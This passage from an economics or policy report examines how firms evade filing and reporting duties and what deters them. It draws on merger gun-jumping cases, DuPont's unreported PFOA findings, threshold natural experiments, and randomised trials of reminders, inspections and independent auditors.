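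Illumina completed its purchase of Grail in August 2021 anyway. It announced the completion publicly, said it would run Grail separately for the time being, and denied that the Commission had jurisdiction. Its contract with Grail was due to expire before the review could finish. Foo (2021) reported a month later that the Commission was already investigating.

In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million, the maximum 10 per cent of its turnover and roughly 6 per cent of the price it paid for Grail. The Commission found that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the large fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and had considered what it might earn from Grail even if it later had to sell the company. This closely matches the calculation in the economic models, with the break-up fee added to the cost of waiting.

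In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from national authorities that had no power to review the deal themselves. The Commission then withdrew its decisions on the Illumina-Grail merger, including the one that imposed the fine. By then Illumina had already spun Grail off.

The only fine in these cases that reached the legal maximum was for breaching a duty that did not apply, so Illumina's confidence in its legal position was justified. A firm that is less sure of its case takes a much bigger risk by closing a deal before approval, because courts rarely remove the duty altogether.

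### DuPont's blood tests

These merger cases all came to light within about three years, but DuPont's failure to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, took 20 years to come to light.

In 1981 DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers at its plant in West Virginia and found that PFOA could pass from a mother to her unborn child. It did not report this to EPA, and it also did not report that the chemical had reached drinking water near the plant. EPA considered both facts reportable under the substantial-risk duty in section 8(e) of TSCA.

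EPA learned of the blood tests in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died near one of its landfills. Bilott had obtained the company's internal documents through the lawsuit and sent many of them to the agency. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, pressed EPA to act in 2003. EPA brought a case in 2004 and settled it in December 2005.

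DuPont said it had met its reporting duties, and it settled without admitting liability. The company may have read "substantial risk" narrowly in good faith, but that is harder to believe because it had two decades to reconsider.

DuPont paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained under any environmental statute without going to court. The maximum was $25,000 a day for each violation until 1997 and slightly more afterwards. Over the roughly 7,200 days from mid-1981 to early 2001, the maximum for the blood tests alone would have been at least $180 million, although DuPont could have argued that a five-year time limit excluded most of that. The penalty was less than 6 per cent of the $180 million and about 0.04 per cent of DuPont's annual sales of roughly $27 billion. The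 daily maximum under TSCA has since risen to $49,772.

### Motives and sources compared

The table shows the original fines in the two EU cases. It compares the combined penalty with the combined maximum for the two mergers in which the US government treated buyer and seller as separate violators.

| Case | Apparent motive | Source of detection | Breach to fine or lawsuit | Share of legal maximum | Share of deal or revenue |
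|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | None; overlooked the duty | The investor himself | 6.5 years | 2% | 0.6% of holding |
| Edwards and Genesis | Avoid delay to two deals | Review of a later deal | 2 years | 16% | 9% of deal |
| Canon and Toshiba | Meet an accounting deadline | Not disclosed | 3 years | Not disclosed | 0.08% of deal |
| XCL, Verdun and EP | Run the target at once | Not disclosed; probably their own filing | 3.5 years | 65% | 0.4% of deal |
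| Altice | Run the target at once | Press | 3 years | 0.5% of turnover, cap 10% | 1.7% of deal |
| Illumina | Close before the contract expired | Complaint, then its own announcement | 2 years | 100%, later withdrawn | 6% of deal |
| DuPont | Disputed; narrow reading or concealment | Opponent in a lawsuit | 24 years | Under 6% | 0.04% of annual sales |

In five of the seven cases, the firm was in a hurry. This fits the earlier calculation, in which delay made up most of the cost of filing an ordinary deal. Edwards is the only merger case here in which the firm also had an obvious reason to fear the reviewers' decision on the deal it didn't file.

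Most corrective merger filings correct failures that appear accidental, and the US agencies sue only firms with a poor excuse. The cases therefore show how deliberate violators think, but they are poor evidence of how common such violators are.

None of the seven cases is known to have started with an insider, and only Illumina's started with a complaint, which may or may not have come from a rival. Insiders and complainants may matter more than the table suggests, because authorities often keep their sources' names confidential. A settlement can also describe a violation in detail without mentioning who reported it.

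The fines vary so much that a firm could learn little from them about what it would pay. Most are also smaller than the famous ones. Mondaq's *The Toll of Non-Compliance* counts 39 decisions on procedural merger violations in 2025 across the countries it surveyed, with fines totaling $62.7 million, an average of about $1.6 million per decision.

### Why the easiest violations to find dominate

Authorities need evidence of a violation before they can bring a case. XCL and Altice had both notified their mergers, so the authorities already knew the parties, the dates and the terms. A firm that never files gives them none of this information. Collins argued that gun-jumping itself can also be hard to detect, because outsiders may notice joint marketing but are unlikely to see most other changes inside a company.

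Suppose 100 firms fail to file for well-publicised deals and another 100 fail to file for quiet ones. If authorities discover half of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, there will be 50 cases about publicised deals and two about quiet ones. Someone who read all 52 would conclude that 96 per cent of violations involved publicised deals, when the true share is half.

Edwards might have belonged to the quiet group. It did not announce its purchase of JC Medical when the deal closed. The FTC would have had little reason to look at a $115 million acquisition below the threshold if Edwards had not agreed the next day to buy the only competitor, in a deal that the agency examined closely.

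For a similar reason, the average delay in the table is shorter than the average for all violations. A merger from 2024 can appear there only if the authorities found the violation within two years. If another failure to file from 2024 surfaces in 2040, its delay will be 16 years, but nobody can count it yet. The average also leaves out violations that never surface.

This matters most for incident reports. DuPont's blood tests reached the EPA because a farmer's cattle died, the farmer found a lawyer willing to sue, and a court made the company hand over its files. The documents that exposed the company concerned a different harm from the one that prompted the lawsuit. If an unreported hazard injures nobody visibly, or injures people who cannot trace the cause, the firm is unlikely to face an opponent with the right to read its files.

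## Natural experiments with thresholds, fines and enforcement

Enforcement cases cannot show how many deals a filing duty prevents, because a deal that nobody attempts leaves no case file. Researchers can estimate the number from a natural experiment, in which a rule changes abruptly for some firms and not for others. If the two groups behaved alike before the change, any later difference between them is probably due to the rule.

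In merger control, the most studied example began on 2 February 2001, when the size below which US companies could merge without filing rose from $15 million to $50 million. The firms that stopped filing broke no law, so studies of the change measure what a filing duty deters, but not how often firms skip a required filing.

### The 2001 merger threshold

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers that became exempt in 2001 with larger ones that were never exempt. The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix* (2018) and leave out 2001.

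| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Filings for them | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of them | 160 | 12 |
| Never-exempt mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Filings for them | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of them | 286 | 250 |

The agencies had been investigating about 7.5 per cent of the smaller mergers, and after 2001 they investigated less than 1 per cent. For the larger ones the share stayed close to 19 per cent. The agencies could still investigate an exempt merger, but they had to hear of it some other way. (The figure of 12 is approximate. Wollmann could see only the Justice Department's investigations outside the filing system, so he doubled them to allow for the FTC's.)

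The number of mergers fell in both groups after 2001, so the totals could hide deals that the exemption encouraged. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between competitors, which are the deals that review mainly threatens, with other mergers. If review had been deterring mergers between competitors, they should have become more common relative to other deals once they were exempt, but not among the larger deals that still had to be filed.

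Wollmann's main estimate is that the exemption led to 324 extra mergers between competitors a year. When he leaves out deals above $150 million, to make the newly exempt and never exempt groups more alike, the estimate is 235. In that narrower comparison, mergers between competitors rose by about 20 per cent relative to other mergers among the newly exempt, and fell by less than 1 per cent among the never exempt.

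Either number is larger than the 160 smaller mergers that the agencies used to investigate each year, and far larger than the 13 mergers of any size that companies abandoned each year because of a challenge, although the agencies more often make companies restructure a deal than drop it. Most of the filing duty's effect therefore came from deals that firms never proposed. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the extra mergers concentrated over $50 billion of output in ten years.

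*Serial Acquisitions in Tech* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 article by John Mayo and Robert Press as also finding that firms moved towards deals below the raised threshold.

### Whether the extra mergers did harm

Stapp (2019) accepts in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the threshold changed merger activity, but not that this change harmed anyone. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are much broader than the markets courts consider. Stapp cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the industry code covered at least 100 times as much commerce as the cartel affected.

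Stapp also suggested that firms might have bought more small companies because doing so had become cheaper and more certain. Lower filing costs alone are a poor explanation because they would have encouraged small mergers of every kind. But review is slower and riskier for competitors even when their merger is harmless, so the 324 probably include some deals that the agencies would have cleared. Wollmann wrote that his results did not show which threshold was best.

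His later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of this criticism. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to a clinic near home, and a local market may have only two clinics. Wollmann's 2020 working paper on the same industry values a typical clinic at about $4 million, so a chain could buy a dozen competing clinics without filing. Medicare, the public insurer, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality, and patients' health shows whether competition has weakened.

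About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them in deals that the parties had to file. The FTC made the companies sell around 300 of these clinics to someone else. It required such sales in almost 90 per cent of the cases where a filed deal would have left a local market highly concentrated. It almost never did so for deals exempt from filing, even when the purchase created a monopoly. Wollmann estimates that, all else equal, exemption made enforcement about 90 per cent less likely.

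After exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration, the yearly survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share of patients who went into hospital rose by 4 points from 64 per cent. Filed purchases showed no such link between concentration and quality, as one would expect if the FTC had already removed the harmful ones.

Wollmann then modelled what would have happened if every dialysis merger had required a filing. He puts the benefit at about $2.1 billion and the cost to the government at $10 million. That cost excludes what firms would have spent on filing, but even at $100,000 for each of roughly 2,000 exempt clinic purchases, their spending would total $200 million, about a tenth of the benefit. The result is harder to apply to other industries, because few small mergers affect customers' survival.

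Outside dialysis, too, the agencies mostly act against mergers that firms have reported. According to the FTC, all but two of the 18 mergers they took action against in the 2025 fiscal year had gone through the HSR system.

### Deals with no published price

In his 2019 study, Wollmann had to leave out every merger whose price the companies had not published, because he could not tell which side of the threshold it fell on. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, a 2023 paper, he found that such mergers made up about 60 per cent of more than 123,000 US mergers between 1994 and 2011.

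Mergers with unpublished prices rose by nearly 50 per cent relative to other mergers after 2001, when many firms no longer had to report their deals to the government and so could gain by keeping them quiet. This suggests that companies don't withhold prices only because a deal is too small to interest anyone. Among the mergers with unpublished prices, those between competitors also increased relative to the rest, by even more than in the original study.

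Wollmann estimated the missing prices from the total cash spent on acquisitions, which accounting rules require listed US companies to report each year. If a company spent $40 million and made a single acquisition at an undisclosed price, the price was presumably $40 million. Most of the prices he could infer this way were between $10 million and $100 million, so the pre-2001 rules would have required a filing for most of these deals. Counting them raises his estimate of the output affected by exempt mergers between competitors from $273 billion to $658 billion.

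Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, tested whether firms fear publicity itself. US securities law requires a listed company to report an acquisition promptly if it is worth at least 10 per cent of the buyer's assets. At that threshold, the share of mergers that companies reported to investors rose by 34 percentage points, and the share that were between competitors fell by 11 points. The fall appeared only among deals exempt from merger filing, and not among those the antitrust agencies already knew about.

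Lawyers advise clients in the same terms. Barrios and Wollmann quote one practice note warning that a press release or newspaper article can alert the agencies and another that discusses "detection risk". The detection probability in the economic models therefore depends partly on the firm, which can limit publicity.

### Pricing a deal just under the line

In 2018 Wollmann did not expect firms to lower their prices slightly to stay below the $50 million threshold, since the HSR rules forbid devices for avoiding a filing. He also could not easily test whether they did, because negotiators like round numbers. His data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only seven between $49.85 million and $49.95 million.

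From 2005 the threshold changed every year in line with the size of the economy, so it was no longer a round number. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart used these changes to study US deals between 2001 and 2019, and summarise their study in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). They found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the threshold, according to their paper's abstract. The cluster moved with the threshold each year. It did not appear in the hotel and property deals that never require a filing, or at the following year's threshold.

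Buyers seem to use contract terms to persuade sellers to accept less. In deals just under the threshold, buyers more often paid entirely in cash, kept the target's chief executive in a job and extended the insurance that protects its directors from lawsuits. They also made more use of earn-outs, later payments that depend on how the business performs and whose value is open to argument when the deal is signed. Most of the targets were private companies. Deals between competitors in the same state and in concentrated industries were especially likely to fall just under the threshold.

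Some of these deals are lawful avoidance, while others may hide part of the price in a side payment, as the government alleged against Edwards Lifesciences. The share of each in the 40 per cent is unknown. A special dividend can also lower a target's price by paying cash to its shareholders before the sale. The FTC has since restricted such arrangements by withdrawing its 2003 advice that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device.

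Kepler and his co-authors also found signs of harm. When direct competitors merged just below the threshold, the share prices of other firms in the industry rose, which is consistent with investors expecting weaker competition. In retail, prices rose after the deal for products that rivals also sold.

Firms evidently pay close attention to filing thresholds, and any fixed number, including the computing thresholds in AI laws, could prompt the same behaviour. One response is to add up a buyer's purchases in the same market and require a review once the total passes the threshold. Jin and colleagues tested this rule on technology deals from 2010 to 2023. For the largest technology companies, it mainly covered small deals that currently escape review, and did little to speed up reviews of deals they already had to file.

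### Exempt takeovers of listed companies

Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, asked whether exempt deals do harm even when nobody has adjusted the price. They studied takeovers of listed companies, where a public share price and a shareholder vote make it harder to move value into side payments. They found no cluster of deals below the threshold, even among the 152 takeovers between competitors.

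They then compared 483 exempt takeovers with 469 that were up to $50 million above the threshold. After the exempt deals, research spending fell by 14 per cent relative to the other group, patents by 34 per cent and capital investment by 8 per cent. Buyers in exempt deals were also 21 percentage points more likely to close a given target site within three years. Competitors became more profitable and cut their own research. If the takeovers had made the merged firms more efficient, the effect on competitors should have been the opposite.

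These effects are surprisingly large for a filing that rarely leads to an investigation. Aggarwal and Baxamusa report that in 2020 the agencies investigated only about 8.4 per cent of the deals just above the threshold. The agencies can also learn about the takeover of a listed company from the newspaper, whether or not anyone files. Aggarwal and Baxamusa attribute the effects to the lasting scrutiny a company faces after one filing. In support, they show that a buyer's exempt deals did more damage before its first reported deal than after it. But they concede that they cannot rule out another explanation, that buyers choose different targets as they grow. Their narrowest comparison, of deals within $10 million of the threshold, supports the main results but includes only 201 takeovers.

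The threshold studies all find signs that exempt deals weaken competition, but they disagree about how a filing duty prevents this. Wollmann presents evidence that it stops competitors from attempting to merge. Aggarwal and Baxamusa find no fewer takeovers than expected just above the threshold, and conclude that firms merge anyway but behave better afterwards. They also find that buyers pay a higher premium in exempt deals, while Kepler, Naiker and Stewart find a lower one.

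The findings probably differ partly because the studies cover different companies. In the years that Aggarwal and Baxamusa cover, listed companies bought 6,458 private targets in exempt deals, over 13 times the number of listed targets. A private owner can take part of the price as a salary or an earn-out, which would explain both the clustering and the low premiums. Wollmann's data include both private and listed targets. Repeating his 2001 comparison separately for each group would show whether the filing duty deters only purchases of private companies.

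A second problem is that nobody outside the agencies knows which deals the parties filed. Aggarwal and Baxamusa treat every deal above the size threshold as reported and consider the further test of the parties' size immaterial. Yet Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, find that thousands of acquisitions go unreported because the rules count assets at book value, which omits most software, patents and know-how. If some of the takeovers counted as reported were exempt, the comparison is less reliable, particularly in research-heavy industries. The agencies could resolve this by letting researchers match the confidential filings to the deals.

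Australia made merger notification compulsory in 2026, and several US states now require notice of healthcare deals. These new duties will provide another test of how notification affects firms. If they mainly deter mergers between competitors, such mergers should become rarer among the deals covered. If the duties instead make firms behave better after merging, the number of these mergers should hold steady while prices and investment improve.

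### How one fine affects other firms

The threshold studies compare what happens with and without a duty to file. In studies of fines, the duty stays the same, and researchers examine how firms respond when they see the regulator punish someone for breaking it.

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied US pulp and paper mills, which had to measure and report the pollution they released into water, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds the following year. Other mills under the same regulator responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

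Suppose a state has 50 mills, each of which breaks its limits in 6 per cent of months. Together they commit 36 violations a year. If fining one mill cuts violations by two-thirds across the state, it prevents 24 of them. The fined mill accounts for only about half a violation of that reduction, so someone who looked only at that mill might conclude that the fine was not worth imposing.

The mills reported their own pollution figures, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than less pollution. Regulators also do not fine firms at random, and one that has started to fine may have become stricter in other ways. Still, the result is relevant to authorities that almost never fine anyone. If firms judge a regulator by its last penalty against another firm, trial sponsors have little reason to expect a fine from the FDA, which has issued eight formal notices over missing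 trial results and no fines.

Other firms can react to a penalty only if they hear about it. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared cases on either side of that amount, where the fines were almost the same but the public heard mainly about the larger ones. The publicity led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An authority that settles quietly, or publishes a finding without naming the firm, loses much of this effect.

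Neither study separates the effect of a larger fine from that of a likelier one, since a newly fined neighbour is evidence of both. Lana Friesen separated them in a laboratory experiment, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), and found that raising the size of the penalty improved compliance more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment. This is the reverse of the pattern in the crime data that Becker cited. The experiment is weak evidence about firms, because participants knew the exact odds and played for small sums, whereas a company has to guess its chance of being caught. There appears to be no field study of filing duties that varies either the size or the likelihood of the fine while holding the other fixed.

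### Two penalty increases without an evaluation

No published study appears to have measured the effect of two recent increases in fines for non-filing, though both look like natural experiments. In August 2016 the maximum HSR fine rose from $16,000 to $40,000 a day. According to the FTC, reported transactions rose 12 per cent, from 1,832 in the fiscal year that ended that September to 2,052 in the next. But they more than doubled from 1,637 in 2020 to 3,520 in 2021, when the fine barely changed. The number of filings follows the number of deals, which varies too much for these totals to show whether the fine had an effect.

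Corrective filings fell from 39 in 2013 to 21 in 2019, which could mean that firms missed fewer filings or that they became more afraid to admit missing them. The higher fine also applied to every company at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

In late 2024, CFIUS raised the maximum fine only for deals worth less than $5 million, which allows a comparison with larger deals. If the size of the fine affects whether firms file, mandatory filings should have risen among the small deals and not among the larger ones. CFIUS has the deal values needed to test this but does not publish them by filing. Mandatory declarations rose in 2025, but the published figures cover deals of all sizes, and export controls were widening the duty to file at the same time.

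### When firms know the inspection dates

Detection depends on timing as well as effort. Under the US Clean Air Act, many particle pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the federal government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used daily satellite readings and found that the air over monitored areas was about 1.6 per cent dirtier on days when the monitors were off.

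The gap came from cleaner air on monitored days, and it was widest when pollution was high and a city risked breaching the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that local governments helped arrange the reductions, although they were supposed to help enforce the standard. The average gap was only 1.6 per cent, so most polluters probably didn't adjust their emissions to the monitoring schedule, but those with the most to lose from a bad reading seem to have done so.

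A monitor that runs every sixth day on a known schedule detects pollution with near certainty on that day and not at all on the other five. If the same number of readings were taken on secret, random dates, a polluter would face a one-in-six chance of detection every day. Checks on filings are also predictable if an authority makes them only at a fixed time of year or searches only the same few databases. Its average probability of detection may look respectable, but a firm that knows the routine faces a much lower probability.

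## Randomised trials of reminders, inspections and auditors

More than 90 per cent of sponsors posted their missing trial results after the FDA sent them a warning letter, but some would have done so anyway. An authority could find out how many by choosing at random which sponsors get a letter. Any large difference in posting rates between the sponsors that got a letter and those that did not would then be due to the letter.

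Researchers have run randomised trials of reminders, inspections and auditors in areas including overdue clinical trial results, pollution audits, product safety and income tax. None of the studies described here concerned merger or investment filings.

### What a reminder can do

Maruani and colleagues tested email reminders in a trial that the medical journal BMJ published in 2014. They studied phase IV trials, which test drugs already on the market. According to Applied Clinical Trials, each had at least one site in the United States and had stopped recruiting patients. They picked some of these trials at random and sent the people responsible a personalised email about the legal duty to post results. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that six months later, results had appeared for 24 per cent of the trials in the email group and 14 per cent of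 the others.

Out of every 100 overdue trials, about 14 would have reported results without a reminder, another ten did so because of the email reminder, and 76 still had no results. Of the 86 that would not otherwise have reported, the reminder prompted about 12 per cent to do so.

Those ten trials are only a rough measure of forgetfulness. Some recipients may never have opened the email, and others may have needed more than six months to prepare their results. The law's coverage was still disputed in 2014, so some of the 76 may not have had to report results. The researchers left out trials if they could not find a public email address for the sponsor or investigator, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah. Those sponsors might have been the hardest to remind.

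However, a sponsor that gets an email from a stranger also learns that somebody has noticed. The researchers planned to make their email look like a survey, according to Veeva's *Posting of basic results of clinical trials*. Some sponsors may have posted because they felt watched, though a research team in Paris had no power to fine them. Even if all ten had just forgotten, most of the missing results need another explanation.

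A 2023 study at the German trial registry had a similar result among researchers who had started registering a trial but not finished. Five weeks after an email reminder, 11 per cent had completed the registration, compared with 4 per cent of those who received no reminder. Here too, almost nine in ten recipients did not complete it. If the emails were not assigned at random, this is weaker evidence than the BMJ trial.

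These results give a rough forecast for the reminders that the FDA sent in March 2026 about more than 3,000 trials. If the reminders worked as well as the emails in the BMJ trial, about 720 of the 3,000 trials would have results within six months, but 420 of those would have had them anyway. The FDA's messages may work better because they came from the regulator, although King & Spalding notes that they sought voluntary compliance. If the FDA had held back a random half of the messages for six months, it could have measured their effect.

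*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* suggests that reminders may do more as part of a wider effort. It cites the EU Trials Tracker, a public tool that shows whether institutions have reported their trials. Campaigners used the tracker to get policymakers to press institutions, whose reporting then improved rapidly. The campaign was not a randomised trial, but it gave institutions more to lose by not reporting, which a simple reminder does not.

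### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Reminders don't help when a firm files on time but reports false figures. Many regulators therefore require an outside auditor to check the figures, but the firm usually hires and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when firms can no longer hire and pay their own auditors, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

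Their trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

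In the study by Duflo and colleagues, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work.

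The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, came under a reformed system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

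Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares what the auditors reported with what the colleges found. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in smoke: auditor reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
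| Particles in smoke: college measured just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: auditor reported within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: college measured within the limit | 56% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. The false readings had clustered just under the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted more attention.

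In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old system and the reform at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the higher readings under the reform were not simply the result of using better auditors.

Plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audit, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and water pollution was 0.30 lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For organic waste in water, at plants that discharge it without further treatment, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, from an average of around 190. A typical plant could achieve that reduction and still be well above the legal limit of 30.

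The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit. The size of the average fall also depends on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

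The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got the whole package. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. They also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor whom the plant cannot dismiss may still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat measurements do little to deter an auditor whose next job depends on pleasing plants.

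Better auditors make filings more truthful, but an authority still has to find the firms that don't file. Of the 473 plants, 28 per cent filed no audit in the first year and 33 per cent in the second, with no significant difference between the two audit systems. This was even though plants that failed to file could be closed and have their water and electricity cut off. Some of the plants that filed nothing had shut or did not have to file. But the reform's effect on pollution was smaller among plants that filed, and Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that some especially dirty plants were not filing under the old system.

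Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, using rough estimates of the harm from pollution. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked. The state regulator was also unusually committed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes under study and had a place on the study team.

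### What inspectors find that firms leave out

In 2007, Norway's environmental regulator began enforcing rules it had hardly policed before, on hazardous substances in goods such as toys and electronics. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia, far too many to inspect, so the agency chose firms at random. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, describes the results of 534 audits between 2008 and 2010. An official visited the firm and filled in a form in 114 of them, and in the other 420 the firm completed the same form itself and posted it back.

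Officials found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, while the forms that other firms completed themselves revealed violations at only 30 per cent. The visited firms were chosen at random, so the two groups should have been breaking the rules equally often. Self-reporting therefore missed about 44 per cent of the violators that a visit would have exposed. (Telle gives 80 per cent, which does not fit these figures.) The true shortfall could be larger, since inspectors also miss violations.

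Some of these firms may have left things out because they didn't know about them, not because they were dishonest. An importer who has never asked what is in a plastic toy cannot report it, but an official on the premises can ask to see the supplier's paperwork. The trial measures how much firms leave out when they self-report, whatever the reason.

A few firms did not return the form. Telle could follow 31 that failed to return it one year but completed one the next. Their violation rate was similar to that of firms the agency had not selected the year before, so they do not seem to have been hiding more violations than others. But the sample is small and excludes firms that never replied.

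The agency also tested a threat by sending a random group of firms a letter saying that it would audit more often and might report serious violations to the police. In the audits that followed, 41 per cent of the firms that received the letter were in violation, compared with 33 per cent of the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the letter helped.

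Actual audits reduced later violations. Of the firms audited in one year, 26 per cent were in violation the next, compared with 41 per cent of firms that had not been audited the year before. A visit reduced the later violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a form that the firm filled in itself reduced it by 12. Part of the form's effect could come from firms learning which answers cause trouble.

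Telle suspects that the letter failed because the agency usually answers a first violation with a warning and a deadline. A firm that expects a second chance can ignore the rules until an inspector arrives and then comply. The prospect of more frequent audits does not deter such a firm, but an actual audit uses up its warning. Sponsors of overdue clinical trials are in much the same position, since the FDA normally warns them twice before it can fine them.

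### A second source for the same facts

*Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that somebody else had also reported, such as wages reported by an employer, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

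If an employer tells the tax authority that it paid someone 400,000 kroner and the employee declares 350,000, a computer can spot the difference without an inspector. In economic models, the employer's report raises the probability of detection almost to one, so even a modest fine makes lying unprofitable on average. If the same person earns 50,000 kroner in cash from private customers, only an audit is likely to reveal it.

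People were chosen for audit at random, so the evasion rates are reliable for both kinds of income. But people were not randomly assigned a kind of income, and those who want to hide earnings may choose work that pays in cash. If so, a second report would not make all of them as honest as employees are about their wages.

The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to random taxpayers in both groups. Telle reports that the letters put the chance of an audit at 50 or 100 per cent, far above the usual level, and calls their effects positive but surprisingly small. The effects may have been small partly because third parties already reported most Danish income, which left little misreported income for the letters to correct. Being audited the year before also raised reported income by only about 1 per cent.

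A second report is useful only if the person making it has no reason to help hide the facts. Under the US merger rules, the buyer and seller usually each file, but both want the deal to close, so if one hopes to avoid a review, the other often does too. Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis both failed to file. An independent laboratory would be a better second source for chemical hazards because it has its own copy of the results and no product to protect. However, US chemicals law does not require it to report substantial risks.

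Telle proposes making firms hire consultants to carry out or approve their self-audits, but a second source hired by the firm can easily become dependent on it. Gujarat had essentially this system, and auditors there misreported more than a quarter of readings in the plants' favour. Telle also proposes collecting comparable information from other firms in the chain of sales. This looks more promising, because suppliers issue invoices for their own purposes and the importer cannot easily alter them.

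### How far the results carry to very large companies

The plants in the Gujarat trial each had less than about $2 million of capital, and the Danish taxpayers were individuals. A multinational with a legal department differs from both, so some of these results apply to it less well than others.

Reminders probably matter less to such a company, because it already pays people to track deadlines. They may still help with incident reports if they reach the staff who see incidents, because a lawyer who knows the deadline may not know that an engineer has seen something reportable.

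The effects of threats are harder to predict. Telle cites a trial in Minnesota by Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian, in which the tax authority wrote to randomly chosen taxpayers to say they were more likely to be audited. Among high-income taxpayers, reported tax liability fell sharply compared with the group that received no letter. One possible reason is that people with good advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and open with a low figure. If so, a company with many lawyers might respond to a warning by preparing its defence. This is one result about individuals, but it is a reason not to assume that well-advised firms respond the way small ones do.

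The evidence on auditors' incentives carries over better to large companies, since the conflict of interest may be worse when the client is large. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared the credit ratings two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Similarly, an auditor with a single enormous client has more to lose by displeasing it than an auditor with 15 small clients has by displeasing one of them. This conflict of interest matters for any rule that lets a company choose its own auditor, including the audit requirements in some new AI laws.

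The Gujarat reform would be difficult to copy, however. Its organisers could assign auditors at random because dozens of audit firms were qualified and more volunteered than the trial needed. A specialised industry may have only three or four qualified firms, some of which already work for the company or its rivals. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Payment from a central fund would be easier to copy because it doesn't require a large pool of auditors.

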